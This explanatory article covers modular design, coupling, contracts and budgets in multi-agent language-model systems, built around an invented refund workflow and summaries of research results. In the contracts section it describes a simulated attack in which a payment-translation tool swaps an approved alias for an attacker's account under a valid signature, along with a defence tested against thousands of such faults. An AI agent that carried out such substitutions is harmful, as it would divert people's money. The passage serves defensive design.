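# Modularity, testing and resource limits in multi-agent AI systems

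## What multi-agent systems are and what it means to build them in modules

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents working on a shared job. An agent, in current usage, is a language model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a database query or a web search. Ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again, until the job is done or something stops it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a working example in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). A lead agent plans how to answer a research question, then starts other agents that look into different parts of it at the same time.

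*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, treats an agent as a software system in which the model is one part alongside control logic, stored state and connections to tools. Building such a system in modules means dividing it so that people can change, test, stop or limit one part without having to deal with all the others, and how to do this is an old question in software engineering.

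### One request, step by step

Take an invented system that handles refunds for an online shop. It has five agents.

| Agent | What it can use | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The other four agents | The final status of the case |
| Records agent | The order database, read-only | Item, price, delivery date, earlier refunds |
| Policy agent | The shop's refund rules | Whether a refund is due, and how much |
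| Payment agent | The payment service | A confirmation number or a refusal |
| Message-writing agent | The shop's email account | A copy of the message it sent |

A customer writes that the kettle from order 4417 arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The runtime, the ordinary software around the agents, puts this message into the orchestrator's context, along with standing instructions and a list of available agents. The context is the text a model receives as input for its next output. The orchestrator is the agent (in some systems a plain program) that splits the job, assigns the parts and combines the results. Its first output is a request to start the records agent with the task "Find order 4417 and report the item, price, delivery date and any earlier refund."

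The records agent is a subagent, meaning that another agent started it to do part of its job. Its context contains its own instructions and that one-sentence task, but none of the customer's complaint. The model inside it cannot access the database directly, so it outputs a tool call, which is structured text containing the name of a query and the order number. The runtime runs the query and adds the result to the context: one kettle, 40 dollars, delivered 12 days ago, no earlier refund. The runtime then calls the model again, and this time the model outputs a short report for the orchestrator.

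Providers count and bill model use in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Suppose the first of those two calls takes in 700 tokens and produces 50. The second takes in all 750, plus 150 for the database's answer, and produces 80. The conversation is now 980 tokens long, but the agent has used 1,730, before any discount for repeated text. Over dozens of turns, the gap becomes large.

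The policy agent receives the facts and the complaint, searches the rules and reports that the customer is due a full refund because the goods were damaged and the customer reported it within 30 days. The orchestrator then starts the payment agent, which calls the payment service, and 40 dollars leave the shop's account. This payment is a side effect, meaning a change an agent makes outside itself, and running the model again will not undo it. The message-writing agent then emails the customer, which is a second side effect. Every message between agents has passed through the orchestrator, so the system has a star topology, where topology means the pattern of which agents may send messages to which others.

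Throughout the run, the runtime records the model outputs, messages and tool calls in order. This record is called the trace. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may finish by saying that a flight is booked when the airline's database has no reservation. Similarly, the refund system's trace could end with an email confirming a 40-dollar refund that the payment service rejected.

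### Hiding decisions behind interfaces

Whether five separately named agents are also five modules depends on how the system is divided. In the classic treatment of this question, *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, the computer scientist David Parnas (1972) divided one small program in two ways. The program takes lines of text, forms every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order.

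The first division followed the flowchart, with one module each for reading, shifting, alphabetizing and printing, and a master module to run them in order. Each worked directly on tables that the earlier ones had left in memory. In the second division, only a line-storage module had direct access to the text. The others had to use calls to it, such as a request for character *c* of word *w* in line *r*. Parnas then considered the decisions that someone might later want to change. One was to pack four characters into each machine word. Changing that decision would mean rewriting every module of the first design but only the line-storage module of the second.

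Both versions might run the same instructions once assembled. They divided responsibilities differently, so Parnas defined a module as "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram". Under his criterion, information hiding, designers list the decisions that are difficult or likely to change and assign each to one module. That module's interface, meaning everything the other modules may rely on, reveals as little as possible about how it works. He thought it "almost always incorrect" to start from a flowchart. He also criticized his own better design because the shifting module's interface specified an order of shifts that nobody needed, which ruled out some simpler implementations.

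The refund system is divided into the steps of a flowchart (look up, decide, pay, write), so the division is good only to the extent that each agent also hides a design decision from the others. The payment agent can hide which payment company the shop uses. The policy agent can hide the refund rules, but only if nobody has copied the 30-day limit into the orchestrator's instructions to save a call. If someone has, changing the limit requires edits in two places, and the shop will eventually miss one.

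Ten years before Parnas, the social scientist Herbert Simon gave a more general account of why separate parts are possible at all. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Simon imagined a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles inside each room. If the temperatures start out uneven, after a few hours the cubicles within a room are at nearly the same temperature, while the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at one temperature. The heat flow can be described by a matrix whose entry *r*<sub>ij</sub> is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of difference. When the cubicles are grouped by room, all the large coefficients fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is zero or smaller than some small number ε.

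Simon called such a system nearly decomposable and stated two properties. In the short run each part behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends on them only in an aggregate way. The first property makes it reasonable to test a records agent alone. The second suggests that the orchestrator needs the records agent's report but not the queries behind it. Because the parts are only nearly independent, they still affect each other, and a test that covers one request can miss an influence that builds up over a thousand.

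Simon's other well-known illustration is about two watchmakers who are interrupted while building watches of 1,000 parts. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the phone, while Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts and loses only the one he is working on. With a 1% chance of interruption at each part, Simon estimated that Tempus needs about four thousand times as long per watch as Hora. Counting the parts in Hora's successful subassemblies as well lowers the ratio to about two thousand. Stable intermediate results are therefore valuable in a system that somebody may have to halt halfway.

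### Coupling, and what a module should allow

Dependence between modules is usually called coupling, which *Structured design* (Stevens, Myers and Constantine, 1974) defines as the strength of association that a connection establishes between two modules. Coupling is stronger when the connection is complicated or obscure, and when it reaches inside a module instead of using the normal interface. It also depends on what passes between the modules. Passing data couples them least, passing signals that steer another module's internal processing couples them more, and coupling is tightest when one module rewrites another's code.

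They paid special attention to the "common environment", which is storage that several modules share. It couples every module that uses it to every other, whether or not their jobs are related. If *M* modules share *N* elements, an error or a change can spread along *N* × *M* × (*M* − 1) paths, so three modules with 25 shared variables already have 150. If the five refund agents all read and write a case file with ten fields, that file adds 200 paths to a system whose diagram has four lines. The 1974 paper recommends splitting the shared area and giving each piece to as few modules as possible.

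Parnas expected modules to let separate groups work with little communication, change one part drastically without changing others, and study a system one part at a time. He also quoted a 1970 textbook in which Gauthier and Pont wrote that developers could test modules independently and trace errors to a specific module. In a modular agent system, a developer should be able to replace, test and stop each component separately, and to set separate limits on its use of resources. Stopping components and limiting their resources matter more for agents than they did for subroutines in 1972, because a subagent can run for a long time, spend money at every turn and take an unpredictable number of turns.

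*Designing LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) defines modularity as the ability to confine changes to a single component, and found that it was a design concern in 53 studies, half of those it reviewed. This count reflects what designers intended. It doesn't show whether changes actually stayed confined, and with language models there are several reasons to doubt that they did.

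### Where language-model agents strain the idea

In an ordinary program, a module that receives the wrong kind of input usually fails at once. Agents often communicate in free text, which rarely causes such a failure. *Loosely-Structured Software* (Zhang and Qu, 2026) points out that classic architecture assumes designers fix the boundaries when they build the system, whereas agents may work out their interfaces in natural language during the run. Anthropic's research system had this problem at first, when Anthropic let the lead agent send subagents short tasks such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. No component crashed, and each did something that fitted its instructions.

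The engineers also found that small changes to the lead agent could unpredictably change how the subagents behaved, which makes it harder to edit one module at a time. A plausible explanation is that free text blurs the 1974 distinction between data, control and code. Each subagent's task is data that the lead agent writes, but it is also part of the program the subagent runs on. Formal contracts between agents can limit what they pass to each other, but any remaining free text is still ambiguous.

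Another difficulty is that the same agent with the same prompt may take a different path each time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this variation in outcomes, sequences of actions and resource use. Their outcome score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of repeated runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 75% of the time scores only 0.25. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Newer models have come out since, so the exact levels will have changed, but a single run is still weak evidence of how well a replacement component works or what resource limit it will need.

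Shared state is the least visible strain on modularity. In a later talk, *Modularization by Information Hiding*, Parnas spoke of "almost invisible connections between supposedly independent modules", and agent systems have plenty of places for these. *A Concurrent Modular Agent* (Maruyama, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) describes a humanoid robot built from more than twenty modules, many of which call language models. It describes the modules as isolated, with no shared internal state, and the failure of one does not directly stop the rest. Their behaviour is hardly modular at all, though, because they read and write a common memory store. One module deletes memories it classifies as unnecessary, and another rewrites the instructions of key modules during operation. On the 1974 scale, the shared store is a common environment, and rewriting another module's instructions is the tightest form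 of coupling. The designers wanted this coupling because they hoped a personality would emerge from the interaction, and the robot ran for 14 hours in a public exhibition.

According to Zhang and Qu, the runtime assembles a context at each step from files such as instructions, plans, tool descriptions and memories, and this text is in effect the agent's program for that step. Agents can rewrite some of those files. If the refund agents share a notes file and the message-writing agent adds "customer is a regular, be generous", the policy agent may later treat the remark as a rule, even though the star-shaped diagram has no arrow between the two agents.

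The agents often share a model as well. When all five call the same one, an update by the provider changes all five on the same day. If that model tends to misread a certain kind of receipt, the policy agent is likely to repeat the records agent's mistake. Ge and colleagues list changes to models, prompts and interfaces among the things that can disrupt behaviour developers had already accepted.

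### A separate prompt and a separate component

Many systems that people describe as multi-agent consist of one model with several sets of instructions. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) takes a workflow in which every agent uses the same model and replaces it with a single conversation where the instructions change at each step. The two versions produce the same distribution of transcripts under three conditions: tools respond to the same input in the same way, the choice of the next agent depends only on the visible history and tool results, and the model either makes no random choices or makes the same ones in both versions. This is because both versions give the same model the same instructions and history at every step, so the probabilities for its next message agree at the first step and at each one after it. In tests on seven benchmarks, the single conversation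 performed about as well as the separate agents.

The result concerns only the output text and does not address what happens when someone needs to stop one role, revoke its access or cap its spending. The practical version also keeps the whole earlier conversation in context, so a records agent that used to start with a fresh context would lose that isolation.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) describes the other kind of separation, in the infrastructure under an agent. The company first kept the session log, the runtime and the workspace where the model's code ran in one container, a self-contained software environment. When the container failed, the session was lost. A bug in the runtime, a lost network packet and a failed container all looked the same from outside, so engineers could not tell which part to repair. They then moved the log out of the container and had the runtime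 call the workspace like any other tool. Now a workspace failure shows up as a failed tool call, and after a crash a new runtime can read the log and continue. They also moved passwords and access tokens out of reach of the model's code, which had previously run beside them.

In the refund system, a payment agent with only its own prompt is a role. It becomes a component when it also has its own permissions, so that only its tool calls reach the payment service; its own state, which other agents cannot edit; and its own budget, which limits how much of a resource it and anything it starts may use. The runtime has to enforce all three, because a line in the prompt such as "use no more than 5,000 tokens" cannot stop the agent from exceeding the limit. Even with all three in place, the payment agent will send 400 dollars for a 40-dollar kettle if the orchestrator passes on that amount and nothing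 checks it.

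## How work is divided among agents and when division helps

Separate permissions, state and budgets turn the five refund agents into components, but they don't make five agents better at refunds than one agent that holds all the tools. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test of whether division improves results, in which single agents and four kinds of group ran on the same tasks.

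### Five arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, a single agent does everything in one loop. Independent agents work in parallel without seeing each other's output, and an aggregator joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralized arrangement, such as the refund system, an orchestrator assigns the work, checks the results and may order another round. Decentralized agents have no orchestrator, and each exchanges messages with all the others over several rounds of debate. The hybrid arrangement has an orchestrator but also lets subagents send some messages directly to each other.

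| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | Model calls grow with | Average turns | Extra turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Nobody | *k* | 7.2 | – |
| Independent | Each agent with the aggregator | *nk* + 1 | 11.4 | 58% |
| Decentralized | Every agent with every other | *dnk* + 1 | 26.1 | 263% |
| Centralized | The orchestrator with each subagent | *rnk* + *r* | 27.7 | 285% |
| Hybrid | As in centralized, plus some subagents with each other | *rnk* + *r* + *p* | 44.3 | 515% |

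Here *k* is the number of steps an agent may take, *n* the number of agents, *d* the number of debate rounds, *r* the number of orchestrator rounds and *p* the number of rounds of direct messages between subagents. In the experiments, the centralized system had three subagents, each with three steps per round, and ran for up to five rounds, so its subagents could make up to 45 calls. The orchestrator needed a few more. The single agent could take up to ten steps.

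The percentages in the last column match the increase in turns, which for independent agents is 58% (from 7.2 to 11.4). Kim and colleagues describe the column as communication overhead, but independent agents send each other no messages.

### Where groups won and lost

The 2026 revision of the paper covers 260 configurations on six benchmarks. The models were GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, all since superseded. Every arrangement had the same tools and task prompts. This table shows changes relative to the single agent's success rate, so the 80.8% gain on financial analysis is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

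| Task | Single agent's success | Independent | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Decentralized groups did best on web research (9.2% better than one agent) and office tasks (5.6% better). On the planning benchmark, every kind of group did worse than one agent, and the hybrid had the smallest drop, 39.1%. Averaged over all benchmarks and arrangements, groups did 0.3% worse than one agent.

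The traces suggest why the results for finance and planning differed so much. One planning task is to craft a diorite wall. A single agent looks up the recipe (six diorite blocks in a two-by-three pattern), moves the blocks into the grid and crafts the wall. The centralized system assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. But the lookup is instant and every agent can already see the inventory, so only the crafting agent was needed, and the other two used up tokens on messages.

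In the financial tasks, one agent could read regulatory news while another went through company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, without any of them waiting for the others. Kim and colleagues rated the two benchmarks almost equally complex, at 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, so complexity alone doesn't explain the gap. Crafting steps depend on each other in a fixed order, while the financial questions can be split into independent parts.

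The paper reports matching compute between arrangements, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. The match looks loose, because single agents and centralized groups had nearly the same overall success rate (46.6% and 46.3%), but single agents had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens. If the groups did use more tokens, their losses are stronger evidence against dividing the work, and some of their gains may be due to the extra tokens.

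### What the 17-fold error figure measures

The most quoted numbers from this paper are that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized ones 4.4 times. The figure is 5.1 for hybrid groups and 7.8 for decentralized ones. These numbers come from an analysis of tokens in the traces, and they estimate how much extra computation coordination failures cause. They are not counts of wrong answers, which could not increase 17 times when the single agent already fails more than half the time.

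A separate measure of error amplification divides the share of tasks the group fails by the share a single agent fails. Kim and colleagues put this at about 1.1 to 1.3. The overall success rates in the paper give 1.18 for independent agents, which failed 63.0% of tasks against 53.4% for a single agent, and 1.01 for centralized ones. So an orchestrator that checks results seems to help modestly. In the paper's regression, the trace-level figure had no significant effect on success once the other measures of coordination were included.

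### How well the results predict new cases

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts success from the model's capability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. It explains 37% of the variation in success on held-out configurations (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). An equation with only capability and the number of tools and agents has an R² of 0.360, so the coordination measures add very little to predicting success rates. But the full equation picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 54% for capability alone.

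The equation is also the source of a popular rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. In the equation, adding agents has a small positive effect (coefficient 0.040) and a negative effect that grows with the single agent's score (coefficient −0.236). These effects cancel at a standardized score of 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, which corresponds to about 45% success. However, the positive coefficient is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the negative one loses significance (*p* = 0.105) when the analysis accounts for all 260 configurations coming from just six benchmarks. The rule is best treated as a reason to measure a single agent's performance before adding more agents.

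Kim and colleagues tested three newer models on web research only. The best group of agents beat the single agent by 3 percentage points with GPT-5.2, by 14 with Gemini 3 Pro and by 14 with Gemini 3 Flash. The hybrid arrangement was never the best, although the equation had predicted it would be for all three models.

### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's research system uses a centralized design for a task that divides well. The lead agent first saves its plan to memory, because the runtime truncates the context if it exceeds 200,000 tokens. It then starts three to five subagents at once, waits for all of them to finish, and then decides whether to start more. Each subagent searches with several tools in parallel, and a separate agent adds the citations at the end. Running searches in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries.

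Short task descriptions led subagents to duplicate each other's work, so the engineers made the lead agent's instructions more specific. Each subagent now gets an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. The lead agent also has rules about how many agents and tool calls to use. A simple fact needs one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison might need two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research can use more than ten subagents. Early versions without such rules sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query.

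On an internal evaluation, a Claude Opus 4 lead with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead and subagents split up the list and found the answer, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

The group also used far more tokens. By Anthropic's figures, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many as a chat, or nearly four times as many as the single agent. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that groups do better mainly because they use enough tokens to answer the question. But this is a correlation, and only an experiment could show whether a single agent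 would have done as well with the same number of tokens.

### One agent with the same budget

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave one agent and five kinds of group the same cap on thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. The questions required linking several facts, and the agents had no tools. At a cap of 1,000 tokens, the single agent scored 41.8% on average and the best group, a debate, scored 38.8%. At 10,000 tokens, the scores were almost equal, at 42.6% for the single agent and 42.3% for the best group. Groups were clearly ahead only at 100 tokens, where the models hardly reasoned.

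Their theoretical argument is short. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything in the single agent's context and *m* a message that one agent writes from *C* for the next. Since *m* is made from *C*, it can't contain more information about the answer:

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *m*)

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An agent that has *C* could always write *m* itself and then do whatever the second agent would have done. So at its best it makes no more errors than the pair.

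A single agent may lose its advantage when its context is long or messy, because models don't use such contexts perfectly. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the context with random tokens, the single agent still led, but at 70% a chain of agents did clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences on the same topic narrowed the single agent's lead but did not reverse it. They tested only one model, Qwen3-30B, so the crossover point may differ for others.

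Other experiments from 2026 favour groups over single agents when both use similar resources. In *SwarmBench* (2026), a group orchestrated by Claude Haiku 4.5 beat the same model working alone on three of four tasks, when the lone model could keep revising until it had spent as much money as the group. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) reports an average of 51.5 for its system on eight benchmarks, against 42.4 for the best single agent with three rounds of self-revision, at about 14,000 tokens each. The margin is narrower in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026). Within the same range of compute, one model sampled ten times reached 68.7%, a debate 70.0% and a layered mixture of models 71.4%.

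These results conflict less than they seem to, because the single agents spent their extra budget in different ways. Tran and Kiela's agent could use all of it for one line of reasoning, while the agents in *SwarmBench* and *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* mostly went back over their earlier answers. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) shows that going back over an answer can achieve little. With GPT-5.5 on data-analysis tasks, an orchestrated group made 4 to 16 times as many model calls as a single agent and was more accurate. The experimenters then rejected the single agent's final answer until it had made as many calls as the group, but it only looked at the data once more and then repeated its answer. The group added a planner that asked for specific evidence and specialists that had to return it.

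The gain from a group of agents doesn't always come just from using more resources, but it may not require separate agents either. A single agent might do as well if it had to plan and check its work in the same way.

### A test close to the refund system

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested that possibility in customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, with a language model playing the customer. The group had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent with access to the database and a policy advisor. This is close to the refund system without its payment and message-writing agents. All three agents shared a limit on output tokens, set at four times the 75th percentile of what the single agent needed per conversation.

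The group did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed the basic validity checks, and tied in the other. On average, it trailed by 28 percentage points. In the shop, groups using the four OpenAI and Google models trailed by 23 to 55 points. The 45% rule predicted that the group would do better in two combinations, where the single agent succeeded about a third of the time, but the group trailed by 13 and 22 points. Without a spending limit, the group matched the single agent in one of these two combinations, where it used 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent typically did, and still did worse in the other.

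About three quarters of the loss came from conversations in which the group ran out of tokens. The policy advisor didn't noticeably prevent wrong changes to the database either. The single agents made such a change in 55 of 1,950 conversations and the groups in 43, a difference that could be due to chance.

Yang and Shi also gave a single agent the group's cycle of planning and review, under the same spending limit. In one of the two combinations below 45%, this agent succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 34% for the plain single agent and 12% for the group. In the other, the rates were 27%, 33% and 19%, respectively. Planning and review therefore did little harm, and most of the group's shortfall came from how it divided the work.

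That division had a serious flaw, however. The orchestrator was never given the definitions of the database agent's tools, and the database agent carried out only 25% of the orchestrator's orders to change data exactly as written. Many of the orders named tools or arguments that didn't exist. Giving the orchestrator the definitions raised the share to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with the fix. A better-built group would probably lose by less. The models were also mostly small and cheap, and with a different simulated customer, the group won by 10 points with the combination that had tied. Still, given the main experiment's result, whoever wants to add agents to a job like refunds has to show that they help.

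### Where to cut a task

Work divides well among agents when its subtasks can start at the same time, as they can in financial research but not in crafting a wall. Anthropic reports that most coding work has fewer parallel parts than research and suits groups of agents less well. Dividing work this way can be worthwhile for speed even when it doesn't improve accuracy. In the simulations of *OrchBench* (2026), a single agent limited to 16,000 tokens of context scored 0.42 for quality, while groups scored 0.73. At 128,000 tokens, the quality scores were almost equal (0.85 and 0.86), but groups still scored much higher for speed (0.56 against 0.20). As models handle longer contexts, groups may keep their speed advantage after losing most of their quality advantage.

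The message that crosses the cut should be short and still contain everything the next agent needs. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, express the trade-off as

gain = *H*(*C* | *m*) − *β*Δ(*m*)

where *C* is again the first agent's context and *m* its message. *H*(*C* | *m*) is the amount of information that the message leaves out, which counts as a benefit because it spares the next agent a cluttered context. Δ(*m*) is the part of the missing information that the next agent needed. The weight *β* is larger for more capable models, which are less troubled by clutter and can make better use of the details. Nobody measures *β* directly, so the formula can suggest whether a cut will help but not by how much.

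Yu and colleagues gave the same sequence of subtasks either to one agent that kept the whole context or to separate agents that passed on summaries. In a household simulation, the second agent only needed to know where an object was. Separate agents raised the success rate there by 19 points with the weak Qwen2.5-7B and by 2 points with the stronger Qwen3.5-27B. In travel planning with strict constraints, where early details matter later, separate agents scored 2 points higher than the single agent with the weak model and 23 points lower with the strong one. When Yu and colleagues deleted the object's location and state from the messages in the household task, success fell with all three models they tried.

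With the strong model, Qwen3.5-27B, the separate agents did slightly better than a single agent only when the single agent had to follow the fixed sequence of subtasks, which made it worse. An ordinary single agent, free to choose its own steps, succeeded in 90.3% of the household tasks, slightly more than the separate agents' 89.5%.

An agent that delegates a task should also be able to check the result without redoing the work. Kim and colleagues found that having an orchestrator or other agents check outputs reduced factual errors most in financial analysis, by 31.4%, which they attribute to the structured numerical outputs of that task.

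In the refund system, it is reasonable to give the records lookup to a separate agent. The request is one sentence, the reply is a few facts, and a program can compare them with the database. The payment step is also suitable, since it needs only an order number and an amount, and the payment service keeps its own record. The policy decision is less suitable because it depends on the customer's exact words as well as the order history. Checking it means reading both again, so the orchestrator might as well make that decision itself.

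Hardly any of these steps can run in parallel, because the policy decision depends on the records and the payment depends on the decision. Dividing them among agents is unlikely to make refunds better or faster. The shop may still want a separate payment agent so that only one component can move money, a benefit that none of these comparisons measured.

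## How contracts define the boundaries between agents

A separate payment agent has to rely on an amount that another agent calculated. A contract makes that reliance checkable by stating what a component may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its own behaviour.

### Preconditions, postconditions and fault

*Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) compares a call from one piece of software to another with hiring a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a package of at most 5 kilograms and pay 100 francs, and the courier must then deliver it within four hours. In software, the caller's obligation is the precondition and the called routine's obligation is the postcondition. If a call breaks the precondition, the bug is in the caller, but if the call meets the precondition and the postcondition still fails, the bug is in the routine.

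Suppose the payment agent's precondition is that the shop has approved the amount. If the orchestrator requests 400 dollars without an approval, the orchestrator is at fault, even though the payment agent sent the money. If the shop approved 40 dollars and the payment agent sent 400, the payment agent is at fault.

Meyer adds that a contract may have no hidden clauses, so a caller who meets the stated conditions is entitled to the result. Prompts make this rule easy to break. If the payment agent's prompt sets a 100-dollar limit that the contract doesn't mention, correct requests above that limit will fail for no reason the orchestrator can see. Under a related rule, which Eiffel Software's *Building bug-free O-O software* describes as honest subcontracting, a replacement component may demand less and deliver more, but never the reverse. If a new policy agent requires a photograph and the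 old one didn't, previously correct calls without a photograph will fail.

Meyer also opposed redundant checks. He held that a condition belongs either in the precondition or in the routine's code, never in both, because each extra check is more software that can go wrong. That works when developers can fix a caller permanently. A language model that met the precondition in every test may still break it on the next call, so an agent system needs to check the precondition while it runs. The runtime can do this with one check outside both agents, which avoids duplicating the check in their prompts.

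### Format, meaning and order

Suppose a message asks the payment agent to refund 40 dollars on order 4417 under approval 881. A format check confirms that the order number, amount and approval number are present and have the right types. It would reject "about forty dollars" as the amount but accept a mistaken 400.

Checking the meaning of a request requires other data. A program looks up approval 881 and confirms that it belongs to order 4417 and covers the amount. This stops the 400-dollar request, but it would accept the same correct request twice. Catching the duplicate requires checking behaviour over time, using rules such as no payment before approval, one payment per approval, and a confirmation email after each payment.

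*Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) applies design by contract to groups of agents that write software. Each agent's contract lists the inputs it needs and the outputs it must produce. For example, a reviewer needs code and must return a review log. Messages have fixed types, and a job moves to the next stage only after passing a verification step. Compared with groups built on an existing framework, these groups reduced failures on short programming problems from 256 to 92 with GPT-4.1-nano and from 112 to 34 with DeepSeek-V3. On tasks that required building a whole program from a one-sentence request, failures fell less, from 103 to 90 with GPT-4.1-nano and from 67 to 29 with DeepSeek-V3. Another language model classified the failures. The study tested the contracts, message types and stages together, so its results don't show how much the contracts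 alone contributed.

### Assumptions and guarantees

The formal version is an assume-guarantee contract, a pair (*A*, *G*). *A* describes the behavior of the component's environment, including the other agents, and *G* describes the behavior of the component itself. A component meets the contract if *A* ⇒ *G* is true of all its possible behaviors, so it has to satisfy *G* only where *A* holds. A payment agent that pays 400 dollars on a false approval may therefore have met its contract, and something else has to check the assumption.

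Here are contracts for two of the refund agents, where the refundable balance is the price minus earlier refunds.

| Agent | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Policy agent | *A*₁: the order record is correct and lists all earlier refunds | *G*₁: every approval it issues is within the refundable balance |
| Payment agent | *A*₂: every approval it receives is within the refundable balance | *G*₂: it pays only approved amounts, once each, and never more than the refundable balance |

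If *A*₁ holds, so does *G*₁, because the policy agent meets its contract. If approvals also arrive as issued, *G*₁ implies *A*₂, and *G*₂ holds because the payment agent meets its contract. The two contracts therefore compose to guarantee *G*₁ and *G*₂, assuming only *A*₁ and faithful delivery of approvals.

Mistakes are easy to miss in the middle step. Suppose the policy agent guaranteed only that an approval is no greater than the price. A test with order 4417 would pass because the kettle has no earlier refund. But a customer who had already received 15 dollars back on a 40-dollar order could get another 40 dollars. Someone has to notice that any part of *A*₂ the policy agent doesn't establish becomes an assumption of the pair as a whole.

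The two agents in this example also rely on each other, because the earlier refunds in the order record are payments that the payment agent made. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with such circular reliance among agents trained by trial and error, where each agent may assume that all the others meet their obligations. Promises of the form "I will if you will" are risky, since two parties can keep them while both misbehave. But they are sound for rules that forbid some event if each agent obeys whenever the others obeyed at all earlier steps, because then no agent can be the first to break the rule.

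Composition also reduces the work of replacing an agent. If developers replace the policy agent, they must show that the new one meets its contract, but they don't have to repeat this for the payment agent. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) reuses arguments about modules in this way, although developers still have to check that each new combination fits together. The method is far from routine for language-model agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found no general framework for verifying arbitrary arrangements of agents part by part, and it lists contracts for components with unpredictable outputs as an open problem.

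### Carrying origin and authority with the data

Faithful delivery is a large assumption in a star topology, where every approval passes through the orchestrator. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) gives an example of how delivery can fail. A policy check approves a payment to the alias "merchant 9". Then a program that translates requests for the payment service looks up the alias, substitutes an attacker's bank account and signs the result. The signature is valid and the tool is on the list of allowed tools. Any permit issued after the translation will match the attacker's version.

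A signature identifies who produced a message, but doesn't establish that the signer had authority for that step or that the output corresponds to the input. Zheng and Yang therefore extend the contract to four parts, (*A*, *G*, *P*, *M*), where *P* lists the fields that must pass through unchanged and *M* lists the transformations a component may make. To replace an alias with an account, the translator must attach a signed statement from a trusted directory that the alias belongs to that account. Each request also carries a record of where its protected values came from and who authorized the task. Before the payment, a final check issues a permit that expires, works once and covers only that exact action.

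In the refund system, the policy agent's runtime could sign an approval containing the order number, amount and expiry time. The orchestrator would pass the approval on but could not change it without detection, and the payment service would accept only approvals with that signature.

Zheng and Yang tested their prototype on 2,560 simulated attacks built from 32 kinds of fault. It prevented all the attacks from causing harm and completed all 700 legitimate tasks, with a median overhead of about 7 milliseconds. The best version that lacked some of the checks let 65.6% of the attacks through. Zheng and Yang acknowledge that the results show the checks work as intended but provide little evidence about attacks that somebody else might invent, because they designed both the faults and the defence.

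### Guarantees that hold most of the time

A program can promise to pay exactly the approved amount. A language model that reads complaints can at best be right in most cases, so its contract needs a probability. Suppose a refund takes five steps and each meets its contract in 98% of runs. The chance that at least one fails is no more than the sum of the separate chances:

5 × 0.02 = 0.10

The whole refund therefore succeeds at least 90% of the time, provided the first step's assumption holds and each guarantee establishes the next assumption. This minimum holds however the failures are related. The success rate is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, if the failures are independent, and 98% if all five steps always fail in the same runs.

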